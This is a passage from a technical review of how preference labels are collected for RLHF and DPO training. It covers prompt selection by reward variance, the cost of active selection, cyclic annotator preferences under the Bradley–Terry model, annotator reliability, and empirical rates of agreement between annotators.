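By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most β times the standard deviation of p* times the root-mean-square size of the second bracket. So a prompt whose responses are all about equally good can't produce a large first update. In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate the variance of p* by scoring five responses per prompt with a reward model. A second theorem covers this estimate but adds error terms that can easily be larger than PVar. A disagreement of 0.125 between the reward model and the policy's implicit reward adds 0.25, the largest value PVar can take.

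This is only an upper bound on the gradient. It gives a reason to skip low-variance prompts, but it doesn't show that the remaining prompts improve the policy.

Guo and colleagues trained separate models on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half and the lowest-variance half. For each prompt, they used the best and worst of the five responses as the training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

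| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Standard errors are typically one to two points, so most of the individual differences could be noise. But the high-variance half matched or beat the random half on all three reported measures in all four rows, which suggests a small real benefit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and that greater contrast helps mainly by improving that quality. This may explain the benefit, because when responses vary widely, the best of five is more likely to be much better than the model's usual answer.

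Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues conclude that selection could greatly reduce annotation costs. But they did not train on a random 10%, which might also have beaten the full dataset. They also describe the labels as human annotations, although UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model.

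### When selection could still pay off

Active selection took about 20 times as long as random selection in Oh and colleagues' test, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training instead of 9. If each cycle collected 64 labels, as the batch size suggests, a full run would take nearly eight hours instead of 23 minutes. That is hard to justify when a reward model provides the labels almost for free. But the extra time is only 2.7 seconds per label, which costs about 0.3 cents if a GPU costs $4 an hour. If people provide the labels at $1 each, active selection would pay for itself by saving even 1% of them.

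Selection can also help more when the model has a lot left to learn. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with a rule that combines high entropy with low confidence about which response is better. They attribute this rule to Muldrew and colleagues, but Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs with high confidence. The table shows accuracy after four rounds of 300 labels.

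| Model and task | Before training | Random | Active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | +4.8 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | +1.0 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% | −0.7 |
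| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% | +8.4 |

The largest gain came from the stronger model on a task where it started at 36%, so gains seem to depend on the room for improvement on the task, not on how weak the model is overall. But a very low starting score can also limit the gain. Llama3-8B solved so few competition problems that many of its pairs probably contained two wrong answers, and no choice among such pairs would help much.

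The third case is a redundant pool, especially with a small budget. As in Das and colleagues' example, a small random sample can miss a rare but important kind of prompt. If 1% of prompts are of that kind, 300 random labels include about three, while the roughly 10,000 labels in each of Oh and colleagues' runs would include about 100. Selecting by uncertainty alone doesn't solve this, because the most uncertain prompts may be nearly identical. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a term that favours prompts from sparsely covered regions of feature space.

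## Annotators who disagree and preferences that no reward fits

Nearly every bound so far assumes that one true reward exists and that each label follows the Bradley–Terry formula independently of the others. When annotators want different things, there may be no reward that fits their choices. Training still returns a reward, but that reward depends on which pairs the collector chose.

### The closest reward depends on the pairs

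Pukdee and colleagues worked out what training converges to in this case. For one prompt, let pᵢⱼ be the actual chance that response i beats response j, and sᵢⱼ the share of comparisons between the two. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is

Σ sᵢⱼ · KL( pᵢⱼ ‖ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) ), summed over pairs,

where KL measures how far the predicted chance of winning is from the actual one. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, one set of rewards makes every term zero, so the shares don't affect the answer. Otherwise the fit has to accept errors on some pairs, and it gives less weight to errors on pairs that annotators rarely saw.

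Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Every annotator is perfectly consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No rewards can reproduce this cycle. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · [ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ ] = 0 for every response i.

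Solving these equations gives the rewards that training would produce with unlimited labels. The last column shows what a policy trained with β = 0.1 would do if all three responses were equally likely before training.

| Labels on A–B, B–C, C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | A 97% of the time |
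| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | B 97% of the time |

With the 45–45–10 split, A wins 61% of its comparisons because most of them are against B, which it usually beats. The fitted rewards predict that A beats C 68% of the time, although two thirds of the annotators prefer C. More labels in the same proportions would not correct this. Moving labels from A–B to C–A changes A's fitted reward from the highest of the three to the lowest.

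A collector can change the proportions afterwards by weighting the labels. Imitating an even split would mean counting each C–A label 3.3 times and each of the others 0.74 times, which makes the estimate noisier. Someone still has to decide which proportions are right. In online training, the proportions also shift with every update because the current policy generates the responses.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence result on their synthetic problem with 16 items. They added up to 20 random three-response cycles per prompt to the preference probabilities, balanced to keep the closest Bradley–Terry rewards the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when the formula held, and from 0.102 to 0.066 with the cycles. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The experiment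 kept the pair frequencies fixed, so it doesn't test whether different frequencies would change the rewards. With other frequencies, the cycles would generally no longer balance, and the target would move as it does in the table.

A milder problem arises when a true reward exists but the model can't represent it, for instance because the features miss something. The general version of their error bound then contains terms that don't shrink with more comparisons. One of them is proportional to

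ε² / (c_B² · λ_conn),

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the best available reward function in the preference probabilities of the collected pairs. With rewards between −1 and 1, 1/c_B² is about 91, so even a small ε can make the bound much weaker. Halving connectivity doubles this term.

### Annotators with different reliability

A common way to model differences between annotators keeps the single reward but lets some people follow it more closely than others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give annotator j a reliability bⱼₖ on topic k:

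P(annotator j prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( bⱼₖ · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ).

An annotator with a reliability of 0 chooses at random. At a reward gap of 2, an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 picks the better response 73% of the time, and one with a reliability of 2 picks it 98% of the time. The same annotator can be reliable on law and unreliable on music.

One label now carries b²·p(1 − p) units of information about the reward gap, where p depends on both b and the gap.

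| Reward gap | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 1 | Reliability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.248 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

Near-ties should therefore go to the most reliable annotators. When the gap is large, a reliable annotator almost always picks the same response, so we can learn more about its size from the mistakes of a less reliable one. For any given gap, the most informative annotator is the one whose reliability multiplied by the gap is about 2.4.

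Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, and they conclude that lawyers should not be the only people judging answers to legal questions. This advice depends heavily on their model, which assumes that non-lawyers make random mistakes, and fewer of them as the gap in quality between two answers grows. If non-lawyers consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, the reward learned from their labels will be wrong.

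The algorithm chooses the pair and the annotator together. After each label it refits the weights and gives every combination the score

b² · p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z,

where z is the pair's feature difference and H adds up the information from all labels so far. The combination with the highest score increases the determinant of H the most, which extends D-optimal design to annotators. Unlike APO's selection rule, this score includes the estimated information in the next label.

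If the reliabilities are known, the design approaches the D-optimal one as the number of labels T grows. In large samples, the region of plausible weights then has no more volume than it would if the collector selected only pairs or only annotators. Once T is large enough, a pessimistic policy based on the estimate has a loss of order at most √(d·log T/T), which matches the standard bound up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem doesn't guarantee a better policy than a simpler design would give, because the loss depends on the error in the direction of the best policy's features, not on the volume of the whole region.

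Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 annotators, five features and 1,000 labels, and then a test on PRISM with a budget of 5,000 labels. In the PRISM test, each reward model picked one of two to four replies. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that users had given the chosen replies. Both columns are for batches of 50.

| What the collector selects | Simulation, error in the weights | PRISM, score of chosen replies |
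|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.29 | 69.7 |
| Pairs only | 1.34 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.11 | 69.3 |
| Neither | 2.96 | 68.7 |

Selecting pairs accounted for most of the gain in the simulation, but on PRISM it did slightly worse than random selection when used alone. With batches of 100, the joint method's lead over random selection on PRISM shrank from 1.0 to 0.5 points. Its lead was larger on some external benchmarks. On an easy set of AlpacaEval pairs, for example, its accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 79.0% for random selection. The simulation results are also less impressive than they look, because the true weight vector has a length of 1.12, so setting every weight to zero would have given a smaller error than any of the methods did.

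For PRISM, the researchers first had to estimate the reliability of 14 groups of annotators on each of 22 topics, 308 combinations in all. The budget of 5,000 doesn't include the labels needed for these estimates. In a separate simulation, the method coped well with wrong reliabilities, but the researchers tested only overestimates.

### One reward or several

Reliability can't be negative in this model, so nobody systematically prefers what others reject. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes later models that drop the shared reward. In one of them, the reward is

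vᵀΘφ(x, y),

where v lists characteristics of the annotator and Θ is a matrix of weights. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Researchers therefore assume that a few underlying patterns explain most of the variation, which means that Θ has low rank. At rank 3 there are about 12,300 free numbers, so a bound of the form √(d/n) would require roughly three times as many labels as for one shared reward.

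The collector then has to cover combinations of annotators and features. If only young people label the pairs, their labels provide no information about how older people's preferences differ, even if the pairs span all 4,096 features.

Separate rewards for the three groups in the cycle would fit every label, and the sampling design would again affect only precision. But a model that gives everyone the same answer can still give only one of A, B and C. The survey treats the choice of target, such as an average reward or one for each subgroup, as a central statistical problem. It also describes methods that train a policy to beat a reference policy's responses without assuming a reward. In the cycle, A usually beats a reference policy that mostly writes B and usually loses to one that mostly writes C. The result still depends on the reference policy, but the developer now chooses that policy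 explicitly.

### How often people agree

Disagreement is common in real preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset, not counting disagreements where nobody saw more than a slight difference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judging the aesthetics of images were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs. They still agreed more when comparing images than when rating them one at a time.

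Experts disagree too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank long research reports written by AI systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as disagreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The paper also reports 82.9% agreement with half credit for such cases, but half credit could raise the figure to 77.5% at most. The 82.9% would be consistent with full credit, which would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

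People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot replies to their own questions, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. They chose the same reply 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better, but with so few comparisons, this 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

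Other evidence also suggests that annotators agree more when preferences are stronger. Hwang and colleagues found less agreement when the systems were close in quality. In *DesignPref* (2025), designers comparing app screens agreed more on the types of screen that drew more strong preferences, with a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared single votes in the HelpSteer3 dataset with the other annotators' votes. Agreement was 96.4% for weak preferences and 100% for stronger ones, but the paper counted only cases where the other annotators were unanimous, so these rates are weak evidence about agreement in general.

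The Bradley–Terry model predicts lower agreement on close pairs too. If the repeated answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were independent draws from the model, the agreement rates of 58.6% for slight preferences and 73.9% for strong ones would correspond to reward gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7, and to label information of 0.21 and 0.13. For annotators like these, a design that ignores label information would lose little, because even their strong preferences are far from one-sided. None of these studies shows whether people are less consistent on close pairs than the model predicts, since that would require knowing the true gaps.

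### What happens to near-tie selection

If annotators are noisier on close pairs, selecting near-ties would require more labels. At a reward gap of 0.5, the better response should win 62% of the time. If people can barely tell the responses apart and it wins only 56% of the time, the gap is effectively 0.25. The pair's term in Zhao and Jun's ρ* then rises from 17 to 65, so finding the right order takes almost four times as many labels.

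Habits are more dangerous than random noise because extra labels don't average them out. Suppose annotators favour longer replies by the equivalent of 0.2 units of reward. A shorter reply that is better by 2 units wins 86% of the time instead of 88%. One that is better by only 0.1 loses slightly more than half of its comparisons, and with enough labels the algorithm learns the wrong order with high confidence. Near-tie selection uses most of its labels on pairs like this.

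There is some evidence of systematic inconsistency, although it comes from ratings rather than pairwise comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to equivalent prompts about harmful content. The scores differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases. Less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the PRISM dataset, one user scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Liu and colleagues built their PRISM comparisons from scores in that dataset.

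A win rate near 50% also has several possible causes. Everyone may be nearly indifferent, or half the annotators may strongly prefer each response. The prompt may also be unclear. Khorasani and colleagues model this last case by dividing the reward gap by a noise level that differs between prompts:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x) ).

Binary labels determine only the ratio of the gap to q, so a gap of 0.2 with q = 1 looks the same as a gap of 2 with q = 10. A near-tie rule would collect many labels in both cases, although clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement over the pair with the larger gap.

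Experiments in which a reward model provides the labels can't reveal any of this, because the labels don't reflect cyclic preferences, groups with opposite tastes or lapses of attention. The labels are usually perfectly consistent even on near-ties, as in Oh and colleagues' tests. If the experimenter instead draws labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, near-ties become noisy, but the labels' probabilities still follow a single reward exactly.

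Using a reward model as the judge can hide the problem as well. For example, Pukdee and colleagues' accuracies on public datasets measure agreement with Skywork, not people, and the two can differ considerably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models matched users' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average. Automatic judges also chose replies that drew on personal information much more often than users did.

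A collector can test for these problems before paying for hundreds of labels on each near-tie. For each of 200 near-ties, one person could label the pair twice and another person could label it once. This would estimate how often people agree with themselves and with each other, each with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If people repeat their own choices but contradict each other, opinion is divided, and the collector should record who gave each label. If they contradict themselves about half the time, more labels on those pairs will help little.
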